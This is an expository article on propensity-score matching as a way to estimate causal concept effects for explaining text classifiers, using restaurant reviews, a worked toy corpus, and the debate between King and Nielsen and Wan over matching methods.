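# Propensity-score matching for explaining text classifiers

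## Concept effects and the need to match texts

Propensity-score matching is a statistical method for estimating a treatment's effect from data in which the treatment was not assigned at random. It pairs people who received the treatment with people who did not but whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to receive it, then compares the outcomes within each pair. The method dates from 1983 and is common in medicine, economics and political science. More recently, researchers in natural language processing have tried using it to explain why a text classifier gives the answers it gives.

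A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of writing and returns a category, or a probability for each of several categories. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or predict from a restaurant review how many stars the diner gave. Most current classifiers are neural networks with so many parameters that listing them would not explain the output to the person who has to act on it. Concept-based explanation instead describes the text by a few properties that people already have words for, called *concepts*, and measures how much each one changes the output. The classifier under study is called the *explained model*, written f.

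*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) includes the restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) are each labeled positive, negative or unknown, where unknown means the review doesn't mention the concept. Here food and ambiance are positive, service is negative and noise is unknown. Suppose that f predicts four stars out of five. The restaurant's owner might want to know how much of the missing star is due to the waiter. Service is then the *target concept*, written T. It corresponds to the drug in a medical study, with the review as the patient and the output of f as the outcome.

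A text can convey a concept without the words that name it. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of political articles, where a classifier could probably still tell whom an article is about without the politician's name. Deleting "rude" from a text and running f again would therefore measure the effect of the word rather than the concept, which is usually less interesting.

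### The average effect and the effect for one text

The standard measure comes from work on images. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the causal concept effect as the average change in a classifier's output when somebody sets a concept to a new value. For a change of T from t to t', and with X for the text, the definition reads:

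CaCE(T, t → t') = E[f(X) | do(T = t')] − E[f(X) | do(T = t)]

E stands for an average over texts. The notation do(T = t') comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and means intervening in the process that produces the texts to set T to t'. This differs from collecting texts in which T happens to equal t'. In an example from Feder and colleagues, a liberal commentator uses different adjectives for a conservative politician than for a liberal one. Anyone who compares articles with and without positive adjectives is therefore also comparing articles about different politicians, and cannot tell whether the adjectives or the politicians changed the classifier's output.

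A small experiment by Goyal and colleagues shows how badly a correlational explanation can go wrong. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical bars, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Given enough training images, the network ignored colour. Switching a bar's colour did not change the prediction, and the CaCE of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, a widely used method that looks for a direction in a network's internal activity corresponding to a concept, gave colour a score of 1.0. On a version of the data where colour and orientation were unrelated, TCAV had given colour a score of zero. The classifier ignored colour in both cases, so the difference in scores came from the data.

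An average can hide a lot, and the restaurant owner is asking about one review. For this purpose Abraham and colleagues defined the individual causal concept effect. Write x for the review and u for everything in the background that helped to produce it, such as the diner, the evening and the diner's habits as a writer. Then:

ICaCE(x, t → t') = E[f(X) | do(T = t'), U = u] − f(x)

The background stays the same, the target concept takes its new value, and f(x) is the output for the existing review. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition and specifies that any concept that depends on the target concept changes with it. The 2019 definition assumed that one concept can change while all the others stay fixed, but the 2019 paper noted that this fails when concepts exclude one another.

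If f returns a probability for each of five star ratings, both effects are lists of five numbers. Feder and colleagues summarise such a list by adding up the absolute changes, so a move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) in a three-class problem counts as 0.6. CaCE depends on the population of texts as well as the model. For example, a classifier that lowers its rating for rude waiters only when the food is good has a larger service effect on reviews of good restaurants than on reviews of bad ones.

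### The text that nobody wrote

The term E[f(X) | do(T = t'), U = u] refers to a *counterfactual text* that does not exist, the review the same diner would have written about the same evening if the waiter had been friendly.

Medical statistics has an older version of this problem. A patient either takes the drug or doesn't, and the outcome of the other choice remains unknown. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, treats it as a missing-data problem, since half of every comparison is absent and the analyst has to predict it. With a text classifier, the counterfactual text is missing rather than the outcome, because anyone who can run f can run it on any text. As Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, producing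 the true counterfactual text would require the complete mathematical process behind the review and the value of every background variable when it was written, and nobody has these for real reviews.

Every practical method therefore uses a substitute for the true counterfactual. A person or a large language model can rewrite the review to make the waiter friendly while leaving the lobster and the decor unchanged. CausaLM instead alters the model's internal representation of the text. It trains a copy of the language model to "forget" the target concept while retaining the concepts that might confound the comparison, then compares the predictions from the original and altered representations.

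Matching compares the lobster review with a review another diner has already written that has good service and is otherwise similar, without changing the text or the model. Gat and colleagues found that their matching method ran at up to 1,000 times the speed of rewriting with a language model. A matched review also records a diner's response to a real meal, whereas "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter" is an editor's guess at what a happier diner would have written. However, the match describes another evening, usually in another restaurant, and any other differences between the two reviews also enter the comparison.

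### A corpus of 100 reviews

A toy corpus makes the danger concrete. Take 100 reviews with only two concepts, food and service, each good or bad. Food is good in 50 reviews, and 40 of those also report good service. Food is bad in the other 50, and only 10 of those report good service. This is roughly what one would expect if some restaurants are well run and others are not. Let the explained model return the probability of a favourable rating, and let its output depend on the two concepts like this, with 1 for good and 0 for bad:

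f = 0.2 + 0.2 · Service + 0.5 · Food

(A real classifier receives words, of course. The formula assumes that each review states both concepts plainly and that nothing else in the wording matters to f.)

| Food | Service | Number of reviews | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 40 | 0.9 |
| good | bad | 10 | 0.7 |
| bad | good | 10 | 0.4 |
| bad | bad | 40 | 0.2 |

Changing the service from bad to good has a true effect of 0.20, because the formula adds that amount whatever the food was like. Someone who didn't know the formula might estimate the effect by comparing the two groups directly. The 50 reviews with good service have an average output of (40 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.4) / 50 = 0.80, and the 50 with bad service average (10 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.2) / 50 = 0.30. The difference is 0.50, two and a half times the true effect.

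The surplus of 0.30 comes entirely from food. Good food appears in 80% of the good-service reviews and 20% of the bad-service reviews, and this gap of 0.6 times food's weight of 0.5 in f is 0.30. A million reviews in the same proportions would still give 0.50, only more precisely. Abraham and colleagues include this raw difference in their comparison of explanation methods and call it CONEXP, for "conditional expectation".

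The definition of CaCE gives the right answer because it removes the correlation between service and food. If service is made good in all 100 reviews, the 50 with good food score 0.9 and the 50 with bad food score 0.4, for an average of 0.65. If service is made bad in all of them, the average is 0.45, so the difference is 0.20. Comparing reviews with the same food quality gives the same number without changing any reviews. The difference between good and bad service is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 when the food is good and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 when it is bad.

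### Which concepts to hold equal

Holding food equal repaired the toy comparison, but holding every recorded variable equal would be a mistake. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) discusses how adding a variable to an analysis can move the estimate away from the effect it should represent, a problem statisticians call "bad control". Whether to hold a concept equal depends on how it relates to the target concept. Researchers usually work this out with a *causal graph*, a drawing with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, in which no chain of arrows returns to its start.

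For restaurant reviews, Gat and colleagues draw a graph in which a node U, the state of affairs behind the visit, has arrows to four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. Each concept has an arrow to the text, as does a node V for style, syntax and length. The text has an arrow to the output of the model f, so the concepts affect the output only through the text. Only the arrow from text to output requires no guessing, because one can run the model.

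Food is a *confounder* for service in this graph. The two are correlated because they share a cause, U, and food also affects the output. Service is therefore associated with the output through a path that goes back to U, then forward through food and the text to f, even though service doesn't cause this association. Holding food fixed blocks the path.

A *mediator* is a concept through which the target concept affects the output. Gat and colleagues give the example of a classifier that suggests diagnoses from a patient's description of symptoms in an online consultation. One disease causes both a cough and a loss of taste, so loss of taste is a confounder for cough. But a bad cough can also give the patient a sore throat, which the patient then writes about as well, so sore throat is a mediator. If the doctor wants the total effect of the cough on the diagnosis, the sore throat has to be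 free to change, because part of the effect passes through it. Matching only patients with equally sore throats would remove that part. Holding the sore throat fixed is correct if the doctor wants only the direct effect, which does not pass through the throat. Which of the two effects was estimated should be reported with the explanation.

A *collider* is a common effect of two variables, and holding it fixed creates an association between them where there was none. The diner's star rating is an example, because food and service both influence it. Suppose that, in a variant of the toy corpus, food and service are unrelated, with 25 reviews of each of the four kinds. The raw difference of 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 is then correct. Now suppose that diners give a high rating whenever at least one of the two was good, and that an analyst compares only highly rated reviews. Every highly rated review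 with bad service must have good food, and f returns 0.7 for it. Only half of the highly rated reviews with good service have good food, and their average output is 0.65, so good service seems to lower the output by 0.05.

Pearl's *back-door criterion* turns these cases into a rule. A set of variables satisfies it if

- the target concept does not affect any variable in the set, directly or through a chain of arrows, and
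- holding the set fixed blocks every path between the target concept and the output that begins with an arrow pointing into the target concept.

These "back door" paths create associations that are not effects. A set of variables that satisfies the criterion is an *adjustment set*. For the effect of service in the restaurant graph, Gat and colleagues choose food, noise and ambiance as the adjustment set and exclude the star rating. Adjusting for U would block the same paths, but U cannot be observed. Stuart similarly advises medical researchers to include variables related to both treatment and outcome, and to leave out any that the treatment may have changed.

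In this graph, style and length (the node V) are connected with service only through the text, so ignoring them does not bias the average effect. But they add noise, particularly in a small corpus, if f has learned a quirk such as treating long reviews as negative. They matter for the individual effect by definition, because the counterfactual text is what the same author would have written on the same evening.

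All of this assumes that the graph is correct. If expensive restaurants have better service, and reviews of them use words that raise f's output, then price is a confounder, and it can't be held constant in a corpus without price labels. Goyal and colleagues thought this problem was intractable for most natural images because no one could list all the confounders of a concept, so they used image generators instead. They also observed that an image is an effect of its concepts, so one cannot simply condition on it. The same is true of a text. Restaurant reviews with four labelled concepts are an easier case, though those four probably don't cover everything a diner might write about.

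### The matching estimator

Once the adjustment set is settled, the estimate itself is simple. Call the text to be explained the *query*, x. Collect the stored texts that have the target value t' of the target concept; these form the *candidate set*. Pick the candidate that is closest to the query by some measure of similarity, and call it m(x). The estimated individual effect is

f(m(x)) − f(x)

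For the lobster review, Gat and colleagues give "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service" as a valid match. It doesn't mention lobster or a waiter, but it is valid because food and ambiance are positive and noise is unknown, as in the query, while service is positive instead of negative. If f predicts 4.0 stars for the query and 4.6 for the match (invented figures), the estimated effect is 0.6 stars.

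The average effect is the mean of this difference over the corpus. Gat and colleagues also include reviews that already describe good service, matching each to a review that describes bad service and subtracting in the opposite order. A review that does not mention service gets two matches, one describing good service and one describing bad.

In the toy corpus, matching on food gives an estimate of 0.20 for every query. Matching at random brings the old error back, because the benefit comes from what the paired texts have in common, not from pairing itself. A query with bad food and bad service has an output of 0.20, and a random good-service candidate averages 0.80, so the expected estimate is 0.60. For a query with good food and bad service, it is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. With 40 queries of the first kind and 10 of the second, the average is 0.50, the same as the raw difference.

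A single match is a noisy guide, and a common refinement is *top-K matching*, which averages over the K closest candidates m₁(x), …, m_K(x):

(1/K) · [f(m₁(x)) + … + f(m_K(x))] − f(x)

Gat and colleagues explain why averaging over several matches should help. They model the output for a stand-in as the output for the true counterfactual text plus an error that is zero on average. If the errors of the K matches are independent and have the same variance, averaging divides that variance by K. This argument depends heavily on the error being zero on average. For the toy query with bad food and bad service, a similarity measure that ignores food gives an estimate of 0.70 from one match four times out of five and 0.20 otherwise. Averaging ten matches gives an estimate near 0.60 almost every time, which is steadier but still three times the true effect.

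The estimator uses f only to obtain two outputs, or K + 1 with K matches. It needs no access to the explained model's parameters or training data, so it works equally well on a small classifier and on a commercial language model behind a paid interface. The candidate texts need labels for the target concept, because those labels determine which texts belong in the candidate set. Stuart recommends choosing matches without looking at the outcomes, so that an analyst cannot pick the pairs that give a welcome answer. For classifiers, choosing pairs without consulting f also lets the analyst reuse them to explain and compare any number of models on the same texts.

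The remaining choice is how to measure similarity. Exact matching is easy with one other concept, as in the toy corpus. The restaurant reviews have three other concepts with three values each, which makes 27 combinations, and a candidate set of a few hundred reviews may contain none with the combination required to match a query. Ten such concepts would make 59,049 combinations. The propensity score is the probability that a review has the target value given its other concepts. It is meant to replace all of those concepts with a single number.

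## The propensity score and what it guarantees

Exact matches can be scarce. Stuart gives the example of the sociologist F. S. Chapin, who in 1947 had 671 treated and 523 untreated people but found only 23 pairs that agreed on all six of his categorical variables. Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983), in *The central role of the propensity score in observational studies*, proved that matching on the probability of treatment is enough to make the two groups alike, even without such pairs.

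Write C for the recorded characteristics of a unit, which statisticians call covariates. For a restaurant review, these are the concepts in the adjustment set. Let T be 1 for good service and 0 for bad service. The propensity score is then

e(C) = P(T = 1 | C)

In the toy corpus, C is just food. Good service appears in 40 of the 50 reviews with good food, so all 50 have a score of 0.8, including the ten with bad service. The 50 reviews with bad food have a score of 0.2. This is a *covariate-based score*, which depends only on the other concepts, so reviews that share those concepts have the same score regardless of the service.

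### Why one number is enough

The score's central property is *balance*: among units with the same score, the covariates have the same distribution in the treated and the untreated group. The proof is short. Suppose someone knows all of a unit's covariates. The score adds nothing, because anyone can compute it from the covariates, so

P(T = 1 | C, e(C)) = P(T = 1 | C) = e(C)

Now suppose someone knows only the score. The units with that score may have very different covariates, but they all have the same probability of treatment, so their average probability is the score again:

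P(T = 1 | e(C)) = E[P(T = 1 | C) | e(C)] = E[e(C) | e(C)] = e(C)

The two probabilities are equal, so once the score is known, the covariates carry no further information about treatment. Independence is symmetric, so the covariates are also balanced, meaning that treatment carries no further information about them.

The toy corpus is too small to show this, since each of its scores belongs to only one kind of review. Suppose a larger corpus also has labels for ambiance, and contains 20 reviews with good food and poor ambiance and 60 with bad food and pleasant ambiance. Half of each kind report good service, so all 80 reviews have a score of 0.5. Good food appears in 10 of the 40 reviews with good service and 10 of the 40 with bad service, so food is balanced at 25% although nobody matched on it. With the toy formula for f, the average output is 0.525 for good service and 0.325 for bad service,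 and the difference is the correct 0.20.

Rosenbaum and Rubin call any summary of the covariates with this property a *balancing score*. The full list of covariates is trivially a balancing score. The propensity score is the coarsest one, meaning that it merges as many kinds of unit as possible without losing balance. A coarser summary would merge units with different propensity scores, such as the good-food reviews at 0.8 and the bad-food reviews at 0.2. Good-food reviews in the merged group are more likely to have good service, so the good-service side would contain a larger share of good-food reviews. In the toy corpus, this merger brings back the raw comparison and its estimate of 0.50. Adding covariate detail to the propensity score preserves balance, so an analyst can, for instance, also match exactly on sex to get separate estimates for men and women.

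Rosenbaum and Rubin tried the score on 1,515 heart patients, 590 of whom had bypass surgery while the rest took drugs. The two groups differed on all 74 recorded characteristics, with F statistics of at least 4.0 and a median of 10.9. The F statistic is around 1 when two groups differ only by chance. Rosenbaum and Rubin then sorted the patients into five equal-sized classes by estimated score and compared surgical with drug patients inside each class. The median F fell to 0.2 and the largest to 3.6, which is better balance than one would expect from random assignment within the classes.

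The propensity score's guarantees apply to groups. Among the 80 reviews with a score of 0.5, a matching program can pair a review that praises the food with one that condemns it. The 1983 result for matched pairs concerns an expected value. If the analyst draws pairs with equal scores at random, the mean difference over many pairs is free of bias, but the result doesn't guarantee this for any one pair.

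### From balance to a causal effect

Balance alone doesn't give a causal effect. That takes two assumptions, which Rosenbaum and Rubin combine under the name *strong ignorability*. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be the outcomes that a unit would have with and without the treatment. For a review, these are the outputs of f for the text the diner would have written after good service and after bad service. The assumptions are

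(Y(1), Y(0)) ⟂ T | C  and  0 < P(T = 1 | C) < 1

where ⟂ means "is independent of". If both hold for the full list of covariates, they also hold for the propensity score alone. The difference between the treated and untreated averages at a given score is then the average effect at that score:

E[Y | T = 1, e] − E[Y | T = 0, e] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | e]

In the toy corpus, matching on the score amounts to matching on food, so it recovers the true effect of 0.20.

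The independence condition rules out unmeasured confounding. The data cannot confirm that it holds, because an unrecorded confounder does not appear in the recorded covariates. *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent* (2026) gives an example from intensive care, in which two patients' charts give them the same propensity for mechanical ventilation but only one was ventilated. The doctor probably saw something that the chart omits. Under the paper's assumptions, such pairs differ systematically in unrecorded severity, even when their scores match exactly. Unlabeled restaurant prices could be a similar confounder in a corpus of reviews. Stuart is somewhat more optimistic, because matching on the recorded covariates also removes differences in unrecorded ones to the extent that the two are correlated.

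The inequality is the condition of *overlap*, also called positivity, which requires that every kind of unit have some chance of receiving either treatment. If all 50 good-food reviews in the toy corpus reported good service, their score would be 1, and the corpus would contain no evidence about how f responds to good food with bad service. Stuart gives the example of a population in which every adolescent who uses drugs heavily also drinks heavily, so matching cannot separate the effects of drug use and drinking. Overlap is a condition on the population, so even when it holds, a small sample may lack suitable matches.

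### Matching on the score in practice

In a randomized trial, the experimenter chooses the score. Everywhere else the analyst has to estimate it. If there are only a few kinds of unit, counting is enough, as with the 40 out of 50 in the toy corpus. With many covariates, most combinations occur once or not at all, and counting would give scores of 0 and 1. The usual solution is logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of treatment, or *logit*, as a weighted sum of the covariates:

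log[e / (1 − e)] = α₀ + α₁C₁ + … + αₚCₚ

Matching on an estimated score can remove about as much bias as matching on the true score. Rosenbaum and Rubin report a simulation with two normally distributed covariates, 50 treated units and a larger pool of untreated units, called controls. In the hardest case, the groups began one standard deviation apart. With 100 controls, matching on the estimated score removed 67% of the bias, and matching on the true score removed 69%. Increasing the pool to 200 controls made a much larger difference than knowing the true score, raising the figures to 90% and 89%.

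Stuart advises analysts to include many covariates, and mentions studies that used 50 or even 100. Leaving out an important confounder can cause serious bias, while including a variable unrelated to the outcome only makes the estimate slightly less precise. The loss of precision is larger in a small sample, especially if the variable strongly predicts treatment, so variables related to the outcome should take priority there.

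The score model isn't supposed to predict treatment as well as possible. A perfect predictor would give every treated unit a score of 1 and every untreated unit a score of 0, so no unit would have a match. Cheong (2026), in *When Better Prediction Reduces Overlap*, calls this conflict between prediction and matching a "predictability paradox" of using machine learning to estimate the score. The conflict becomes severe when the model's input includes a text that already states the treatment.

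Once every unit has a score, the simplest procedure is *nearest-neighbor matching*, which gives each treated unit the control with the closest score. Analysts usually measure closeness on the logit scale, because equal gaps in probability can correspond to very different gaps in odds. Scores of 0.01 and 0.05 are as far apart as scores of 0.50 and 0.54, but in the first pair the odds of treatment differ by a factor of five. Most programs are also *greedy*, meaning that they match one treated unit at a time, so an early unit may take the control that a later one needed more. *Greedy caliper propensity score matching can yield variable estimates* (Komen, Belitser and colleagues, 2021) reports a simulation study showing that estimates can be unstable when greedy matching also limits the distance between matched units.

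That limit is called a *caliper*. A treated unit with no control inside the caliper drops out of the analysis. *Optimal caliper widths for propensity-score matching* describes an early study in which Cochran and Rubin matched on a single continuous confounder. In one of their settings, a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations removed 99% of the bias, 0.6 removed 89% and 1.0 removed 74%. Rosenbaum and Rubin later suggested that similar figures should hold for the logit of the propensity score. A caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the logit is now a common choice.

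The analyst also has to decide whether a control can be matched more than once. The most common design in medicine uses each control once, in one-to-one pairs with a caliper, according to *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment*. In the toy corpus, 40 reviews have bad food and bad service, but only 10 have bad food and good service. If each control can be used only once, 30 of the 40 queries go unmatched. Half of the remaining bad-service reviews then have bad food, compared with four-fifths of the original 50. The estimate is still 0.20, because the toy effect is the same for every review. If bad service mattered more to f when the food was bad, the estimate would describe the matched reviews but not the original 50. Reusing controls keeps all 40 queries, but their estimates then depend on the same 10 reviews, and one oddly worded review can affect many of them.

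The last step before looking at outcomes is to check the balance. The usual measure is the *standardized mean difference*, calculated for each covariate separately:

d = (mean among treated − mean among untreated) / √[(s₁² + s₀²) / 2]

where s₁² and s₀² are the variances in the two groups. Analysts commonly accept an absolute value of up to 0.1. In the toy corpus, with good food coded as 1 and bad food as 0, the means before matching are 0.8 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.16. So d = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, fifteen times the limit. After matching on the score, it is zero. If a covariate fails the check, the analyst can revise the score model and match again, since no outcome has yet influenced the choice.

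*Autonomic Vulnerability Phenotype, Regional Cerebral Oxygen Saturation, and Postoperative Delirium*, a study of elderly surgical patients, used propensity-score matching in a way typical of current clinical practice. It estimated the scores with logistic regression, then matched patients one-to-one with their nearest neighbors, without reuse and within a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations of the logit. It set a limit of 0.10 on the standardized mean difference and obtained 98 pairs.

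Matched data can pass the balance check and still give unreliable confidence intervals. In simulations for *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026), matching brought the average absolute difference below 0.035 for each of five covariates, but the confidence intervals from the matched data contained the true effect less often than they should have. The matched partners had close but unequal propensity scores, and the theorem requires equal scores.

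### King and Nielsen's objection

King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, accept the 1983 theorems but argue that they are a poor guide to matching. They begin by comparing two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomized experiment, a coin toss decides each person's treatment. In a fully blocked experiment, the researcher pairs people with identical covariates and then tosses a coin within each pair. Both give unbiased estimates, but the blocked experiment balances those covariates perfectly every time, while the completely randomized one balances them only on average over many repetitions. King and Nielsen cite data in which the standard errors of the two designs differed by up to a factor of six.

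Matching on covariates is meant to recover a blocked experiment from the data. Matching on the propensity score can only recover a completely randomized one, because it ignores any differences between units with the same score. King and Nielsen showed this with 1,000 simulated datasets, each combining a matched-pair experiment, a completely randomized experiment and 50 controls unlike any treated unit. When they removed the worst matches one by one, propensity matching discarded the 50 unsuitable controls but didn't distinguish between the two experiments. Matching on *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far apart two units are on all covariates after adjusting for the covariates' scales and correlations, removed the units in the randomized experiment before the matched pairs.

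King and Nielsen go on to argue that propensity matching can do harm beyond this loss of information, because removing units at random makes imbalance worse. For example, a sample with one treated man, one treated woman, one untreated man and one untreated woman is perfectly balanced on sex. Removing one treated and one untreated person at random leaves a man and a woman half the time. In larger samples, the expected squared difference between the group means is proportional to 1/n, so it grows as n shrinks.

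Tightening the caliper first removes pairs with very different scores, which improves balance. Eventually the remaining pairs have nearly equal scores, and the tiny gaps within pairs are almost unrelated to how well the covariates match. Dropping the pair with the largest gap is then much like dropping a pair at random, and imbalance rises. King and Nielsen call this the *propensity score paradox*.

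They simulated it with two covariates, X₁ and X₂. They drew 100 controls from a square running from 0 to 5 on both covariates and 100 treated units from a square running from 1 to 6. The outcome was X₁ + X₂ plus random noise, with 2 added for treated units, so the true effect was 2. They fitted 512 regression models to each matched dataset, varying which squares, cubes and products of the covariates the models included. The variance of the 512 estimates measured *model dependence*, or how much the answer depends on the analyst's choice of model. They averaged the results over 100 datasets. As they removed more units, model dependence at first fell under both methods. It kept falling under Mahalanobis matching but then rose steeply under propensity matching. The largest of the 512 estimates, which an analyst hoping for a large effect might choose to publish, followed the same pattern. A plot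 of the pairs showed that this happened because propensity matching paired units from opposite corners. A unit with a high X₁ and a low X₂ can have the same score as one with a low X₁ and a high X₂.

The pattern also appeared in real data. King and Nielsen reanalyzed a survey of 3,141 people on civic education in Kenya and a study of 2,627 country-years on sudden cuts in foreign aid. One-to-one propensity matching made the groups less alike in the Kenyan data, but at first made them more alike in the aid data. In both cases, imbalance grew each time they tightened the caliper further, while matching on the covariates kept reducing it. They found similar patterns in almost all of more than 20 unpublished datasets. A few with much worse initial imbalance improved before the paradox appeared.

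Most users would not have noticed the problem, since only 6% of the 230 applied articles King and Nielsen read repeatedly checked balance and revised the match. Another 80% used plain one-to-one greedy matching, and the remaining 14% did so after exact matching on a few important variables. The objection doesn't apply to other uses of the score, such as weighting units by it or dividing them into classes, as Rosenbaum and Rubin did with the heart patients.

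### Replies and new tests

Wan (2024) replies most directly in *Propensity Score Matching*. Wan agrees that two people with the same score often have different covariates, but points out that these differences are due to chance and are as likely to go one way as the other, so they cancel out over many pairs. King and Nielsen's measure of imbalance doesn't reflect this canceling because it averages distances, which are never negative. Wan also objects to their demonstration of bias. The largest of several hundred estimates will be too high even in a perfect randomized trial, so a high maximum is not evidence against matching. And if balance is already good with a caliper of 0.2 standard deviations, there is no reason to tighten the caliper further.

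Wan tested this on 5,000 simulated samples of 1,500 people, with five confounders, about 30% of the people treated, and calipers from 20 standard deviations down to 0.0002. The Mahalanobis distance between the groups fell as the caliper shrank to 0.2, then rose as it shrank further, as King and Nielsen would predict. But averaged over the samples, the signed standardized difference in the one confounder Wan tracked stayed near zero at calipers of 0.2 and below. The simple difference in outcomes between matched groups was nearly unbiased over the same range. In another simulation, where the confounders had curved and interacting effects, a linear regression on the unmatched data estimated the effect as 1.37 when it was actually 1. After matching with a caliper of 0.2, the same incorrect regression was nearly unbiased.

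These results refute the claim that a tight caliper by itself biases the estimate. The other half of the objection remains, because Wan averages over thousands of samples and an analyst has only one. Chance imbalance in that sample still moves the estimate away from the truth, and the error tends to grow as the sample shrinks. Wan accepts that propensity matching is usually less precise than matching on the covariates when both yield a similar number of pairs.

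The dispute over 512 regressions hardly matters for text classifiers, since the matching estimator fits no regression. Chance mismatches matter more, because they can cancel out of the average effect over a large corpus, as Wan describes, but not in the explanation of a single review. For a single review, King and Nielsen's preference for partners that agree on the covariates themselves is the better guide.

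Careless programming can also make propensity matching look worse than it is. *Centroid-Referenced Mahalanobis Matching (CRM)* (2026) compares a new rival method with propensity matching in four simulated scenarios. In an earlier version of the paper, the propensity program silently dropped a treated unit if its nearest control was already taken. The corrected program looks for the nearest control still available within the caliper. After the fix, propensity matching kept far more treated units and achieved the best compromise between balance and sample size of any matching method in three scenarios. In the fourth, the two groups lacked overlap by design, and no method reached acceptable balance while keeping enough units.

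### Coarsened exact matching

King and Nielsen recommend *coarsened exact matching* as one alternative. The analyst divides each covariate into a few bins, for example by turning years of education into levels of schooling. Units that fall into the same bin on every covariate form a cell, and the analyst drops cells that don't contain both treated and untreated units. The analyst then estimates the effect from the original values of the remaining units, with weights if the cells contain unequal numbers. Narrower bins bring the method closer to exact matching but leave more units without a match.

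Wan (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of Coarsened Exact Matching*, disputes that this is an improvement. People in the same bin can still differ, and the treated people may consistently have higher values. Unlike a chance mismatch, this difference doesn't shrink as the sample grows. In simulated cohorts of 2,500 to 12,500 people, the imbalance under coarsened matching never approached zero. With five confounders and no further adjustment, coarsened matching also gave more biased estimates than propensity matching.

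More covariates make the choice of bins harder. For the 5,000 people in Wan's main simulations, a standard rule gives 14 bins per covariate. With seven covariates, that produces more than 100 million cells, and most of the data went unmatched and the estimates became erratic. Three bins per covariate produce only 2,187 cells. This kept enough people for coarsened matching to do slightly better than propensity matching when the regression fitted afterwards had the correct form. It did worse when the form was incorrect.

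Binning is not much of a problem for restaurant reviews, because their concepts have so few values that an analyst can leave the values unmerged. Coarsened matching is then the same as exact matching. The case for the propensity score is strongest when there are too many concepts to match exactly.

A major limitation of Wan's comparison is that the simulations estimated the propensity score with a model of the correct form, as Wan states. Earlier studies had found propensity matching more biased than coarsened matching when the form was wrong. Wan suggests flexible machine-learning models as a safeguard, since they can capture curved relationships and interactions that a plain logistic regression misses.

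## How a concept predictor supplies the score for a text

A logistic regression estimates the propensity score from a table of covariates, but a restaurant review is a string of words. Gat and colleagues therefore estimate the score with a *concept predictor*, a separate classifier trained to predict the value of one concept from a text. They used propensity matching as one of six baselines for their own matching method, and they describe it in only one sentence: estimate P(T = t' | x) with a concept predictor, then match on this score.

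The concept predictors are copies of RoBERTa, a neural network that has already learned a good deal about English from a large body of text. Gat and colleagues fine-tuned one copy for each concept, which means that they continued its training on reviews with labels for that concept. A classifier of this kind ends in one number per value. For service these are z₊, z₋ and z_? (positive, negative and unknown), and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

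P(T = k | x) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₊) + exp(z₋) + exp(z_?)]

This probability is the *text-based score*. Gat and colleagues also used the predictors to filter out failed rewrites and to find reviews with the same concept values, so the propensity baseline needed no extra training.

### The algorithm

Written out in full, the procedure is short:

```
Preparation
  for each concept T:
      g_T = RoBERTa, fine-tuned to predict T from labeled texts

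Explanation of f on query x, for the change T: t -> t'
  D = all stored texts labeled T = t'        (the candidate set)
  s = probability of t' that g_T gives for x
  for each candidate m in D:
      s_m = probability of t' that g_T gives for m
      d_m = |s_m - s|
  M = the K candidates with the smallest d_m
  return (average of f(m) over M) - f(x)
```

Suppose the query is the lobster review and the change is from bad to good service. The review contains the phrase "rude waiter", and the predictor gives positive service a probability of 0.03 (this and the other figures here are invented). Three candidates have scores of 0.62, 0.95 and 0.99, and f predicts 3.5, 4.6 and 4.4 stars for them, compared with 4.0 stars for the query. The candidate at 0.62 is the closest, so a single match gives an effect of 3.5 − 4.0 = −0.5 stars. Averaging all three gives about +0.17 stars.

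The candidates' scores and the outputs of f on the candidates don't depend on the query, so an analyst can compute them once and store them. A new query then needs one run of the concept predictor, one run of f and a search through the stored scores.

The published settings for the restaurant reviews were:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Labeled reviews | 1,463, split at random into two equal halves |
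| First half | training the concept predictors |
| Second half | stored texts from which the candidates come |
| Concept predictors | four RoBERTa models, learning rate 0.00001, batch size 16 |
| Changes to explain | 24, six for each of the four concepts |
| Matches per query | K = 1 and K = 10 |

The split also makes the scores of queries and candidates comparable. Neural networks tend to give extreme probabilities to texts they trained on, and neither the queries nor the candidates were among those texts. The second half contains about 730 reviews, but only those with the right label can serve as candidates for a given change. Some of the 24 changes had 250 or fewer candidates. Gat and colleagues call the choice of ten matches arbitrary.

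### What the description leaves open

For propensity matching, Gat and colleagues cite a 2018 primer by Umberto Benedetto and colleagues in a heart surgery journal. A surgeon's data would come with a table of patient characteristics, and an analyst can't rely on a general primer alone to apply the method to a neural network that processes reviews. Anyone who wants to repeat the baseline therefore has to make several choices.

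Which candidate is closest to the query can depend on the scale used to measure closeness. If the query has a score of 0.01 and two candidates have scores of 0.001 and 0.05, the first is closer in probability but the second is closer on the logit scale. The scale only matters when there are candidates on both sides of the query. If every candidate scores higher than the query, as in the lobster example, the lowest-scoring candidate is the closest on either scale. Miscalibration also matters only when there are candidates on both sides, as long as it distorts the gaps between scores without changing their order. A predictor that turns every true probability of 0.7 into 0.9 has this kind of miscalibration.

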